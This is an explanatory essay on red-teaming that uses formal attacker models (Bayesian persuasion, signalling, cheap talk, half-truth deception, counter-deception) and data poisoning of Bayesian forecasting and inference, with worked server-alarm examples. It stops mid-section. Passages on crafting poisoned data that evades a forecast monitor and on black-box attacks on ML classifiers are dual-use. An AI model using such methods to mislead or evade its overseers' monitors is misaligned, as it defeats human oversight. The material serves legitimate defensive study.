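# Red-teaming with models of attackers who influence a defender's decisions under uncertainty

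## What an attacker can change in a defender's decision

Red-teaming is the practice of testing a system, a plan or a model by playing a capable opponent against it. In its most familiar form, authorised hackers break into a company's network to find the weak points before criminals do. An opponent can also win without breaking in, by leading the people or software in charge to make a bad choice, such as ignoring a real alarm or acting on a false one. Formal models of such opponents come from game theory, the psychology of choice and Bayesian decision analysis (the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain but have probabilities). In these models, the defender makes a decision and the attacker tries to influence it for its own ends.

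Red-teaming comes from soldiers and intelligence analysts. The name is fairly recent, but armed forces had long played war games against simulated enemies, according to the Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a review for the US Secretary of Defense. Games at the US Naval War College between 1923 and 1935, for instance, showed that aircraft carriers could act independently, when naval doctrine still centred on the battleship. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973*, finds an early intelligence case in a Vietnam-era CIA report on the Vietnamese communists' will to persist. After the surprise attack on Israel in 1973, the director of central intelligence, William Colby, proposed a standing mechanism to challenge the consensus of analysts. The proposal failed, but it helped prepare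 the way for the "Red Cell" that US intelligence set up after September 11, 2001. WTOP (2026) reports that the method has since spread to cybersecurity and, increasingly, AI safety.

### The server and its threshold

Suppose an operator must decide whether to shut down a server that may be under attack tonight or leave it running. Leaving it running during an attack costs L. Shutting it down when there is no attack costs C in lost business. Shutting it down to stop an attack and leaving it running when there is no attack both have zero cost.

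Let p be the probability of an attack. The expected utility of an action is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by how probable the decision-maker thinks they are. Every outcome here is a loss or a zero, so the better action is the one with the smaller expected loss. Shutting down has an expected loss of (1 − p)C, and leaving the server running has an expected loss of pL. Shutting down is better when pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

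p > C/(C + L).

If C is $10,000 and L is $90,000, the threshold is 10 percent. An operator who shuts down at p = 11 percent will do so needlessly about nine times in ten, but shutting down is still the right decision. The threshold depends on how costs are counted. If a shutdown cost C even when it stopped an attack, the threshold would be C/L, or about 11 percent.

The operator estimates p, the probability of an attack tonight, from evidence. For example, a log might cover 1,000 past nights, 20 of them with attacks, so p is 2 percent before any alarm. The alarm rang on 16 of the 20 attack nights and on 98 of the 980 quiet ones. Since 16 of the 114 nights with alarms had attacks, p rises to 14 percent if the alarm rings tonight. If it stays silent, p falls below half a percent. The updated probabilities, which take the data into account, are called the posterior. The Bayes action is the action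 with the highest expected utility under the posterior. After an alarm, the Bayes action is to shut the server down, which has an expected loss of 8.6, against 12.6 for leaving it on. If there is no alarm, the Bayes action is to leave the server on.

### Four places to push

An attacker who wants the server left running must either get the operator's p below 10 percent or get the operator to stop using p.

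An attacker can change the messages the defender receives, either by silencing the alarm or, more subtly, by setting it off on quiet nights. If false alarms double from 98 nights to 196, only 16 alarms in 212 are real, p after an alarm is 7.5 percent, and the operator should ignore the alarm. This works even on an operator who knows what the attacker has done, because the alarm has become less informative. Models of Bayesian persuasion build on the same fact. In these models, a sender commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal, and the rule still influences a rational receiver who knows it.

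The log is easier to attack than the alarm, and the effects of tampering with it last longer. If an attacker relabels five of the 16 correctly flagged attacks as false alarms, the log shows 11 real alarms in 114, or 9.6 percent. Changing those five entries in a thousand makes the defender leave the server on every time the alarm rings, even though the alarm works as well as before. This is data poisoning, which means deleting, copying or changing data to shift the conclusions drawn from it.

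Many defenders never compute a posterior. They repeat whatever has worked before, as do tired staff and software that learns by trial and error from rewards. For example, an operator might remember only the average loss from each response to an alarm. If the attacker trips the alarm on ten nights without attacking, each shutdown causes a loss of 10 and each night left running causes none, so the remembered averages are 10 and 0. Without this manipulation, they would have been 8.6 and 12.6. The operator learns to ignore alarms, and the attacker can then carry out a real attack at the eleventh alarm.

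Finally, an attacker can change the operator's forecast of what the attacker will do. The log covers past attackers, and tonight's may differ. By looking weak, an attacker can encourage the operator to believe that the likely intruder has lost interest or lacks the tools. If the operator then halves the starting figure to 1 percent, an alarm raises p only to about 7.5 percent.

Several of these were at work in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israel had to decide whether to call up its reserves, and a false alarm would have been expensive. The US Department of Defense's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* explains that Israel could mobilise 200,000 reservists but could not keep them in the field for long without wrecking its economy. Brookings' *Enigma*, a study of the intelligence failure, says that Egypt hid its build-up behind an exercise that the Egyptian press announced for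 October 1 to 7. Egypt kept the secret so well that 95 percent of the captured soldiers whom Israel later surveyed had learned of the war on the morning it began.

A false alarm that spring also affected Israel's judgment. A highly placed Egyptian source had warned of war in mid-May, and Israel had called up some reserves, but nothing happened. On October 3 the head of research in military intelligence reminded the prime minister that his service had been right in May. Brookings' account doesn't suggest that Egypt staged the May scare, but the scare had the same effect as a staged one. The May and October judgments both rested on a forecast that Israeli officers called "the concept", which held that the Arab states would not start a war they were bound to lose. A later Israeli army investigation, cited in The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir*, found that Egypt and Syria knew how much Israel relied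 on its estimate of their fear, and supplied false information about that fear.

The threshold rule can also explain a decision that might otherwise look inconsistent. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (2019), from the Tel Aviv institute INSS, recounts that on October 5 the chief of staff, David Elazar, put the regular army on high alert although the head of military intelligence rated war extremely unlikely. Alerting soldiers already in uniform costs much less than calling up reservists, so its threshold is lower, and the same small p can justify the alert but not the call-up. The alert fell far short of what Israel needed when the war began the next day.

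### When the attacker is choosing too

The attacker chooses p based on what they expect the operator to do, though so far we have treated it only as a number to estimate. For a simple example, we can leave out the alarm and suppose that the attacker gains 10 by attacking a server that stays running, loses 40 if the operator shuts the server down in time and the attacker's tools are exposed, and gets nothing by staying away.

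| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Shut down** | defender 0, attacker −40 | defender −10, attacker 0 |
| **Leave running** | defender −90, attacker +10 | defender 0, attacker 0 |

A best response is the action that does best against what the other party does. If the attacker is sure to attack, the operator's best response is to shut the server down. If the operator is sure to shut down, the attacker's best response is to stay away. If the attacker is sure to stay away, the operator's best response is to leave the server on, which invites the attack again. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own alone, has to involve chance. Here the attacker strikes one night in ten and the operator shuts down one night in five. At those rates each side is indifferent between its two actions, and the operator loses 9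 a night on average. The attack rate equals the operator's threshold of 10 percent because the operator would shut down every night if attacks were more frequent and would never shut down if they were rarer.

Suppose the operator announces a policy and sticks to it. This makes the problem a Stackelberg game, in which one party commits to a strategy and the other observes it before responding. If the operator commits to shutting down at random on slightly more than one night in five, an attack loses money on average, so the attacker stays away. The operator's loss drops from 9 to just over 2. This works only if the attacker sees the policy but not tonight's choice. If the attacker can check whether the server is on before moving, the operator loses 90 by leaving it on, and so does best to shut down every night and lose 10.

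*A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (2021) gives an example of that last case. The attacker sees whether the defender has put up a defence. It attacks if there is none, for an expected payoff of 60, and otherwise stays away, for a payoff of 0. Working backwards from these responses, the defender expects −100 from defending and −160 from not defending, so it defends. The attacker can also move first. In *Integrating Sequential Hypothesis Testing into Adversarial Games* (2025), the red team leads and the blue team then optimises. That paper also reverses the usual roles in deception, with the blue team practising it and the red team trying to counter it.

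The operator may not know whom it faces. A Bayesian game, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced in 1967 and 1968, models this by giving each player a private "type" and letting the others hold probabilities over types. In equilibrium, every type plays a best response given its beliefs. Suppose some intruders are determined: they gain 40 from a successful attack and lose 10 from a failed one, so they attack unless the server is down more than four nights in five. If the operator shuts down on just over one night in five, it deters casual intruders but not determined ones, so the probability of an attack equals the probability that the intruder is determined. Deterring both types loses the operator about 8 a night, which is worthwhile once the probability of a determined intruder passes 8.6 percent.

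All of this assumes that the operator knows what each type of attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) also considers adversarial risk analysis, in which a defender who lacks that knowledge assigns probabilities to the attacker's aims and beliefs and uses them to forecast the attack.

### What a model of an attacker has to state

The defender's loss was 2, 9 or 10 depending on who moved first and what each side saw, even though the stakes in the table stayed the same. A result about an attacker means little unless the modeler specifies both, along with the attacker's aims and budget.

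Attackers with opposite aims can use the same tactic. The attacker in the table floods the operator with false alarms so that the server stays on, while a saboteur who only wants the server offline would send the same false alarms hoping that the operator believes them. The attacker's budget also matters because the operator's decision changes at a threshold. Altering five log entries changed what the operator did after an alarm, but altering four would have left p at 10.5 percent and the decision unchanged.

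Attackers also differ in how much they know about the defender. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine-learning systems partly by this knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and internal design. A black-box attacker has little or none, and typically can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between. In the server example, a white-box attacker knows the 10 percent threshold and has read the log, while a black-box attacker has to trip the alarm and see whether the server goes down. According to NIST, recent black-box methods for fooling a classifier typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so having little knowledge is less of a handicap than it sounds. The Defense Science Board observed that military red-team exercises can also vary the level of access to the target.

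Real attackers are often less sophisticated than the worst-case attackers whom white-box testing is usually meant to simulate. NIST cites an analysis of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among them. Attackers had made these with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring, and there was no sign of the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

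### Mirror-imaging and the two uses of a model

The easiest way to fill in the attacker's column of the table is to ask what one would do in the attacker's place. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a CIA text on errors of judgement, calls this mirror-imaging, which means filling gaps in one's knowledge by assuming that the other side will act as one's own side would. In 1977 US intelligence had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts dismissed it because they thought South Africa had no enemy against whom such a weapon would be useful, but this was an American view of South African interests. India's nuclear test in 1998 came as a surprise partly because analysts assumed that fear of US sanctions would deter the new government. Heuer concedes that an analyst with no insight into the other side may have no alternative, but advises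 against putting much confidence in the result. Game theory does not correct this error, because an equilibrium can be computed just as precisely from the wrong payoffs.

Models of attackers therefore have two uses. The first is to generate attacks. A tester uses the attacker's aims and budget to compute the five log entries worth changing, then checks whether the defender notices. This fits the definition of red-teaming in the University at Albany's *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms*, which is simulating an adversary's decisions in order to improve defences. The second use is to test the model itself by confronting a defender built on one picture of the attacker with an attacker who does not fit it. That is closer to what a former member of US Central Command's red team, writing in War on the Rocks, calls "an internal audit of thought". The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook*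 (2021) gives the two jobs to different groups, with a "red cell" to play the adversary and a "red team" to challenge the organisation's own plans and assumptions.

Some formal work now models the gap between the opponent a defender imagines and the real one. *Adversarial Decision-Making in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) treats the "actual" red team separately from the one the blue team envisions. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) measures how much the gap can weaken automated network defenders. Its pessimistic defender prepares for an attacker with full knowledge, and its optimistic defender for an attacker with none. In the experiments, the attacker with no knowledge did extremely well against the pessimistic defender, even though that defender had prepared for a better-informed opponent.

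## Attackers who choose what the defender is told

A saboteur who wants the server offline can try to scare the operator into shutting it down, but an operator who expects scare tactics will discount them. Economists study this problem as a game between a sender, who has information, and a receiver, who has to act. How much the sender can influence the receiver depends on what keeps the sender from lying. In signalling games, lying directly reduces the sender's payoff, while in cheap talk it does not. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender cannot lie because they have committed beforehand to a rule for what to tell the receiver.

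The server example can illustrate all three, with new numbers. A real attack is ready on 30 percent of nights. The operator now loses 10 from either a needless shutdown or an attack on a running server, so it should shut down only if the probability of an attack is above 50 percent. Without further information, it leaves the server on. The attacker gains 10 from any shutdown, whether or not a real attack was coming.

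### Messages that cost a bluffer more

In a signalling game, a sender with a private type picks a message, and the receiver sees it, updates its beliefs and acts. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007), a survey of the field, defines two extreme outcomes. In a separating equilibrium, each type sends a different message, so the receiver learns the type. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same message, so the receiver learns nothing.

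Suppose the attacker threatens to flood the server with traffic and gives a short demonstration. An attacker with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) pays 0.2 for each minute of flooding, while a bluffer has to rent the capacity at 1.2 a minute. A ten-minute demonstration costs the attacker with the botnet 2. It costs the bluffer 12, which is more than a shutdown is worth to the bluffer. The operator can therefore shut down after a ten-minute demonstration and ignore threats that come without one. The types separate because a strong signal costs less for the type the operator ought to take seriously. Economists call the general form of this requirement the single-crossing condition. In Michael Spence's original example, able workers find education easier, so employers can infer ability from a degree.

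Ten minutes is one of many demonstration lengths that can separate the types. The range runs from 8 minutes 20 seconds, where bluffing stops being worthwhile, to 50 minutes, where the real attacker would give up. There is also a pooling equilibrium in which nobody demonstrates because the operator would assume that any demonstration came from a bluffer. No demonstration takes place, so nothing contradicts that belief. Game theorists usually exclude such cases by asking which type has most to gain from an unexpected message. A bluffer could never gain from a ten-minute demonstration, so the operator should attribute one to a real attacker.

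This test selects the cheapest separating equilibrium. Sobel points out that, oddly, the outcome depends on which types are possible but not on how common they are. If 99 attackers in 100 had botnets, the operator would shut down without any demonstration, yet in the selected equilibrium all 99 still pay for one.

Suppose the hosting company now cuts off any flood after five minutes. A full demonstration then costs a bluffer only 6, so bluffing is worthwhile if the operator always gives in. In one equilibrium, real attackers always demonstrate and bluffers do so 3/7 of the time. Since bluffers make up 70 percent of attackers, half of all demonstrations are bluffs. This puts the operator at the threshold, and the operator gives in 60 percent of the time, so bluffers gain nothing on average. Demonstrations occur on 60 percent of nights and shutdowns on 36 percent.

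### Free messages

An email announcing an attack costs nothing to send. If some wording led to a shutdown, the attacker would send it every night, and the operator would learn nothing from it. Sobel gives the general rule that free messages cannot change what the receiver does when every type of sender wants the receiver to take the same action. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* add that when the two sides' interests are directly opposed, every equilibrium gives both the same payoff as "babbling", in which the messages carry no information. Babbling is always an equilibrium, even when the two sides' interests agree, because a sender has no reason to choose words carefully for a receiver who ignores them.

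*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies cases where the two sides' interests partly overlap. For example, a security contractor might know how serious tonight's threat is, a number t drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The operator decides how much of the network to close, a number a on the same scale, and wants a = t. The contractor bills for emergency work, so it wants a = t + b, where b is positive. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between a and the value it wants.

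Exact reports cannot be part of an equilibrium here. If the operator took them at face value, the contractor would report t + b, and if the operator then subtracted b, the contractor would exaggerate more. But with b = 0.1, there is an equilibrium with vague reports, in which the contractor calls every threat below 0.3 "low" and every other threat "high". The operator responds with the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. A contractor who sees a threat of exactly 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both. The contractor prefers the low response for smaller threats and the high response for larger ones, so it has no reason to lie.

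An equilibrium with more than two ranges needs the same indifference at every boundary. The contractor's ideal at the boundary, t + b, must lie halfway between the midpoints of the two neighbouring ranges, and this makes each range 4b wider than the one below it. N ranges fit between 0 and 1 only if

2bN(N − 1) < 1.

A bias of 0.01 allows seven ranges, 0.05 allows three and 0.1 allows two. At 0.25 or above there is only one range, so the contractor conveys nothing. The ranges are widest at the top because the contractor exaggerates upwards, so the operator learns least about the worst threats. Even so, with b = 0.1, two ranges cut the operator's average squared error to 0.031, from 0.083 with no information. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, leaving the theorem intact.

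Cheap talk is therefore a better model of a biased adviser than of an enemy. The saboteur, who wants a shutdown every night, cannot cause any through cheap talk.

### Committing to a rule

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) instead studies a sender who chooses how to generate evidence before seeing any of it, and must then disclose whatever it shows. In the paper's example, a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but the law requires disclosure of the results. The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get a conviction. The server example in this section uses the same probabilities.

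Suppose the attacker fixes the alarm's settings in advance and the operator knows them. The alarm rings in every real attack and on 3/7 of harmless nights. In 100 nights there are 30 real attacks and 30 false alarms. Since half the alarms are real, an alarm raises the operator's posterior to 50 percent, just enough for a shutdown. At exactly 50 percent the operator is indifferent, and the model assumes they choose the shutdown, as the attacker prefers. Slightly fewer false alarms would remove the tie. The operator shuts down on 60 nights in 100, although only 30 have attacks.

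This alarm doesn't help the operator. The operator decides correctly on the 30 nights with real attacks and the 40 silent nights, or 70 percent of the time. An operator who had no alarm and always left the server on would also be right 70 percent of the time. An accurate alarm would make the operator right every night, with 30 shutdowns.

The attacker cannot make the operator more worried every night, because a rational receiver's posteriors must average to the prior. Here an alarm produces a posterior of 50 percent on 60 percent of nights, and silence produces a posterior of zero on the rest:

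0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, for any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, some disclosure rule produces it. The probability that the rule sends a given message in a given state is the state's posterior after that message, times how often the message occurs, divided by the state's prior. For an alarm on a harmless night, this gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7.

The attacker must now choose the best set of posteriors, which can be found by plotting the attacker's chance of a shutdown against the operator's posterior. The chance is 0 for posteriors below 50 percent and 1 from there on. If a rule splits the operator's beliefs between two posteriors, its value is the height at the prior of the line joining those two points on the graph. The best achievable values therefore form the concave envelope, the lowest curve that lies on or above the graph and never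 bends upwards. Here the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the posterior goes from 0 to 50 percent, then stays flat. At the prior of 30 percent, its height is 0.6.

In any yes-or-no decision of this kind, the largest share of nights on which the attacker can cause a shutdown is the prior divided by the threshold. The operator in the previous section, with a prior of 2 percent and a threshold of 10 percent, could face up to 20 shutdowns in 100 nights. A low threshold protects against missed attacks but makes needless shutdowns easier to cause. Under the attacker's best rule, silence makes the operator certain that there is no attack, while an alarm raises the probability of an attack only to the threshold. A more convincing alarm would have to be false less often, so it would cause fewer shutdowns.

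Defenders can use the same method. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) describes a model by Edward Lazear in which the police choose what drivers are told. Suppose two officers cover ten miles of road, and drivers speed on any mile where the chance of meeting an officer is below 40 percent. If the officers pick their places at random, the chance is 20 percent everywhere and drivers speed on all ten miles. If they always patrol the same two miles, drivers speed on the other eight. The police do best by announcing a five-mile zone and patrolling at random within it. The chance there is then 40 percent, so drivers keep to the limit on those five miles.

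The concave-envelope method came out of a similar worry about revealing too much. Between 1966 and 1968 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency employed a group of game theorists, including Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler. One concern, Kamenica writes, was that the Russians might learn something about the US arsenal from American tactics in arms talks. Aumann and Maschler developed the method to study this problem.

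### Why would an attacker keep to the rule?

On harmless nights, the attacker would rather ring the alarm every time than 3/7 of the time. But if the attacker can do that and the operator knows it, the alarm rings every night, the operator's posterior stays at 30 percent, and there are no shutdowns. The attacker gets the 60 percent shutdown rate only by committing to the 3/7 rate in advance.

Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the commitment assumption with cases such as legal duties to disclose, preregistered clinical trials, and public product tests. These institutions bind people who operate in the open, and few of them apply to a hidden attacker. But there are other ways an attacker can lose the freedom to lie. For example, an intruder who changes the alarm's sensitivity once and then loses access cannot set it off at will. Kamenica also cites work on reputation, which can sometimes replace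 commitment when one long-lived sender faces a series of short-lived receivers. The operator also needs to know the rule, but can learn it from a long enough log of past alarms without anyone announcing it.

Commitment can also be partial. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a central bank whose official report may or may not bind the policymaker behind it, and a weaker bank's messages persuade less. Suppose that in the server example the official alarm settings hold with probability x. Otherwise the attacker can ring the alarm freely, and the operator can't tell which is the case. As long as x is at least 4/7, the attacker can make the official settings more accurate, keep the overall false-alarm rate at 3/7 and still get 60 shutdowns in 100 nights. Below 4/7, even perfectly accurate settings cannot offset the false alarms the attacker rings freely, so the operator ignores every alarm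 and shutdowns drop suddenly from 60 to none.

Even where an attacker could not plausibly commit, the model gives a red team a worst case. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender with full commitment does at least as well as under any other form of communication, including signalling and cheap talk. The 60 percent is therefore an upper limit for an attacker who only sends messages, provided the operator is rational and understands how those messages are produced.

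The ceiling is lower if the operator can check alarms. If a reliable check costs 2, it is worth making whenever the posterior is between 20 and 80 percent. To get a shutdown without a check, the attacker has to make alarms 80 percent reliable, which cuts shutdowns from 60 nights in 100 to 37.5. The operator never runs a check. Kamenica reports a general result by Matyskova that the sender always has an optimal rule that leaves the receiver no reason to investigate. The threat of investigation never helps the sender, but it can sometimes make the receiver worse off.

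### A defender who suspects nothing

The ceiling disappears when the operator does not know that the attacker controls the alarm. If the operator still thinks the alarm rings only for real attacks, the attacker can ring it every night and get a shutdown every night. The operator is then right 30 percent of the time, far less often than with no alarm.

Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Deception through Half-Truths*, asked how much an attacker can mislead an observer without lying, just by hiding true facts. In their model, yes-or-no facts about the present determine the probabilities of yes-or-no facts about the future. The attacker sees all the present facts and hides up to k of them. The observer sees the rest and predicts the future by correct Bayesian reasoning, but treats the hidden facts as missing by chance. The attacker may want to move the prediction as far as possible from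 the truth or as close as possible to a chosen false prediction.

Hiding facts can provably make an observer's beliefs almost as wrong as beliefs can be. The proof uses a large number of facts, each of which is rarely true, and a future that depends on whether any of them is. For example, a network has 1,000 machines, each with about a 0.7 percent chance of being infected, and will fail if even one is. About seven infections are likely, and the chance of none is only one in a thousand. The attacker hides the seven infected machines and leaves the other 993 visible, with readings that are clean and true. The observer still gives each hidden machine a 0.7 percent chance of infection, and so concludes that the network has a 95 percent chance of being safe.

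A more suspicious observer would notice that seven readings are missing and that seven infections were likely. Game theorists call the result of this suspicion unravelling. Suppose the sender cannot lie but can stay silent, and always wants the receiver to think well of it. The best type of sender then proves its quality. The receiver now thinks less of a silent sender, so the second-best type also prefers to prove its quality, and so on down. Sobel notes that senders voluntarily disclose everything in this case. The reasoning requires the receiver to know that the sender had the facts and could have shown them. On a real network, readings also go missing because of dead batteries and lost packets, and an operator who treated each gap as an infection would raise many false alarms.

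Estornell and colleagues give examples of how a rational observer can fail to suspect deception. Automated traders began to learn from the list of outstanding buy and sell orders once it became available, and many of their methods proved vulnerable to fake orders. At the time of the paper, standard software for self-driving cars had almost no protection against deliberately misleading inputs.

The same work has some apparently comforting results about how hard the attacker's problem is. In general, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a set of facts to hide that is anywhere near the best one, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The proof turns a logical formula into a network in which a good choice of what to hide would reveal whether the formula can be true. If each future fact depends only on how many of its causes are present, the attacker has a weak guarantee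 of at least 1/n of the best possible effect, where n is the number of facts. If the effects add up, the problem is easy, because hiding each fact shifts the prediction by a fixed amount and the attacker can hide the k facts with the largest shifts.

However, a defender should not rely on the hardness of the general problem for protection, because hardness results describe the worst case and an attacker may face an easier one. In experiments on randomly generated networks, a greedy method that repeatedly hides the fact whose omission does the most damage was highly effective, even though it has no guarantee. It did badly only on networks that the researchers had built to defeat it, where the algorithm with the weak guarantee did better. An attacker can run both and keep the better answer.

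### Deception answered by deception

So far the attacker has moved only once. When two sides watch each other over time, each can try to deceive the other while being deceived itself. *Adversarial Decision-Making in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Systems* analyzes such a case in full, again with the usual roles reversed, and the blue team starts the deception.

The blue team steers something like a vehicle, with velocity V and position Y. Its task is to keep V close to a target at little cost. It has two controls. The first, α, changes the velocity gradually, and the second, β, shifts the position directly:

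dV = α dt + noise, dY = (V + β) dt + noise.

The task gives no reason to use β, so any use of it is deception. The blue team imagines that the red team sees only the position and uses it to test two hypotheses. The first is that β is zero, and the second is that β follows a pattern f(t)Y, where f is a function of time that the blue team has picked. The imagined test is sequential, updating as each observation arrives. It uses the likelihood ratio L, the probability of the observed path under the second hypothesis divided by its probability under the first. A positive log L is evidence for the pattern, and a negative log L is evidence for no deception.

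The blue team wants its observer to believe in the pattern, so it minimises

cost of the task − w × (expected log L),

where w is the weight that it puts on deception. Because the costs are quadratic and the motion is linear, the problem reduces to six ordinary differential equations, which a computer can solve easily. They have exactly one solution as long as w does not exceed a limit, equal to the cost coefficient of β times the variance of the position noise. The best controls are linear in V and Y. With w at zero, the blue team never uses β. At the limit, β follows the pattern exactly and α does only the work of the task. In between, the two jobs interfere with each other.

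Simulations of 10,000 runs, with a pattern that oscillates, show what the deception costs:

| Weight on deception, w | Cost of the task | Expected log L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | −96.98 |
| 0.025 | 0.44 | −87.26 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | −78.14 |
| 0.075 | 1.32 | −69.55 |

The blue team quadruples the cost of its task and moves the test in the direction it wants, but log L is still far below zero, so an observer running this test would conclude with great confidence that there was no deception. According to its formula, log L is positive only if β follows the pattern at more than half strength. The largest weight in the table is only 12 percent of the limit, which leaves β far too weak.

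The real red team knows more than the imagined one because its agents inside the blue team can report the pattern f and how the blue team will respond to it. These agents can also replace f with another pattern. The red team moves first. It wants log L to be low because it can then trust the positions it observes. Its ideal seems to be f = 0, which makes the two hypotheses identical, so the blue team chooses to stop deceiving. The paper proves that this is a local optimum for the red team when w is more than half its limit. However, a blue team that meant to deceive would be unlikely to adopt a pattern with no deception, so the model adds a penalty for moving f away from the original.

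The counter-deception works well in simulation. When the blue team's deception is strong, the expected log L is 23.21 with the original pattern. After the red team plants its own pattern, it falls to between 0.04 and 2.17 under one form of penalty and between 0.50 and 5.00 under another, depending on the penalty's weight. Three numerical methods gave largely the same results. In a repeated version, two rounds of planting brought both log L and the cost of the blue team's original task close to their values without deception. The task's cost fell, but the blue team lost its cover without noticing.

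Much of that success comes from how the model treats suspicion. Suspicion enters as a penalty in the red team's calculation, but the blue team never refuses a planted pattern or looks for the agents who supplied it. In the repeated version, the penalty in each round depends only on the change from the pattern the blue team currently holds, so the red team can make a large change in small steps without being penalized for the total. The paper acknowledges that a real blue team might not accept each new pattern, and leaves modeling that decision to later work.

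## Attackers who alter the defender's data

An attacker who can change the defender's records doesn't need to send messages. The defender can apply Bayes' rule correctly, choose the Bayes action and still do what the attacker wants, because the data are wrong. In the first server example, where the log held 16 real alarms and 98 false ones, relabelling five entries was enough to lower the probability of an attack after an alarm below the operator's 10 percent threshold. That attack was simple enough to work out by hand, but in a model with dozens of unknown quantities the attacker has to search for the entries to change.

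### Steering a forecast

Naveiro (2021), in *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models*, searched for false inputs that would lead a forecaster to make the decision an attacker wants. In the main example, an advertising company forecasts visits to a web page to decide whether to place an ad there. The ad costs 100 and earns 0.95 per visitor, so it is worth placing if the company expects more than about 105 visitors. At period 500, the company forecasts about 80 visitors for period 550, when the ad would run, so it should not place the ad. An insider who wants the company to waste its money adds fake visits during the 20 periods before the decision. The model projects recent growth forward, so a few extra visits steepen the trend enough to raise the forecast for period 550 above 105.

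The company also monitors its forecasts. When a new count arrives, the company divides the count's probability under its own model by the count's probability under an alternative model. A low ratio means that the company's model predicted badly. A single low ratio may be chance, so the monitor multiplies the ratios over runs of recent consecutive counts and tracks the smallest product. A ratio of 0.5 is unremarkable, but four in a row give a product of about 0.06. If the smallest product falls below a set level, the company stops trusting the model.

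The attacker knows how the monitor works and looks for fake visits that keep this product as high as possible while making the ad look worthwhile. A randomised search found fake visits that reversed the decision and left the monitor's readings close to normal.

In another example, an attacker falsifies three weeks of a supermarket's sales figures so that it orders 116 units of a product for the weekend instead of 136. The search again aimed to avoid setting off the monitor. It lowered the sales figures gradually over three weekends, and the model adapted to what looked like falling demand. For comparison, Naveiro then looked for the smallest total change to the data that would achieve the goal, which is the usual definition of a subtle attack. That attack also cut the order to 116 units, but it set off the monitor, so the size of a change is a poor guide to whether a defender will notice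 it. However, the gradual attack required knowing exactly what the supermarket was monitoring.

### Deleting and copying real records

A check against the original source might expose invented figures. In *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025) limit the attacker to deleting or copying genuine records. They call the defender "oblivious" because the defender's model does not account for an attacker.

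Each record X gets a whole-number weight w. A weight of 0 deletes the record, 1 leaves it alone, and a larger number is the number of copies in the altered data. If θ stands for the unknown quantities, the defender's posterior after the attack is

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × p(X₁ | θ)^w₁ × p(X₂ | θ)^w₂ × … × p(Xₙ | θ)^wₙ.

The attacker has a budget B for the total number of deletions and extra copies, and cannot raise any weight above a limit L.

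In the server log, deleting six of the 16 real alarms leaves 10 in 108, or 9.3 percent, and the operator stops responding to alarms. Deleting only five would leave 10.1 percent, and the operator would still respond. An attacker who can only make copies has to add 47 false alarms. Deletion takes far fewer changes here because real alarms are scarce. Carreau and colleagues point out that it is also harder to detect, since a defender can search for duplicates, although removing them may throw away genuine repeats.

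In their version of the problem, called posterior attraction, the attacker specifies a complete target posterior and chooses the weights that bring the defender's posterior closest to it. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. If weights could be fractions, the problem would be convex, meaning that a search moving steadily downhill would reach the best solution. At each step, a record gains weight if the target explains it better than the defender's current posterior does, and otherwise loses weight.

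On a dataset of 404 Boston house prices, the attacker tried to hide the effect of the number of rooms on price. Changing 30 records cut the estimated effect from 3.2 to 0.8 and barely changed the estimated effect of a house's age. In another test, on data from a trial of small business loans in Mexico, the clean data gave an estimated effect on profits of −4.71, with a 95 percent credible interval (a range with a 95 percent posterior probability of containing the true value) that included zero. After 20 changes to the set of 16,560 records, the estimate was 6.28 and the interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43. A policymaker who had been ready to drop the loans would expand them after seeing the altered data.

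Having to specify a complete target can also hinder the attacker. In the loan data, removing one extreme record would by itself strongly raise the estimated effect. But when the attacker had a moderate target and could delete only one record, the method selected a different record, and the estimate moved only from −4.71 to −3.67. Deleting the extreme record would also have changed the estimated amount of noise in profits, which the target required to stay the same. The attacker had no interest in the noise but had to specify a value for it.

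### Aiming at the decision

*Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) removes this requirement by changing the measure of distance. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average of each function in a set under two distributions and takes the largest difference. The attacker chooses the set. If it contains only the features that the attacker cares about, the squared distance reduces to the sum of squared errors in those features' averages, and the rest of the posterior is unconstrained.

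A decision depends on the posterior only through expected utilities, which are themselves averages, so the attacker can target them directly. Suppose the attacker wants the defender to choose action A. For every rival action k, define the utility gap

g(θ) = utility of k − utility of A, when the truth is θ.

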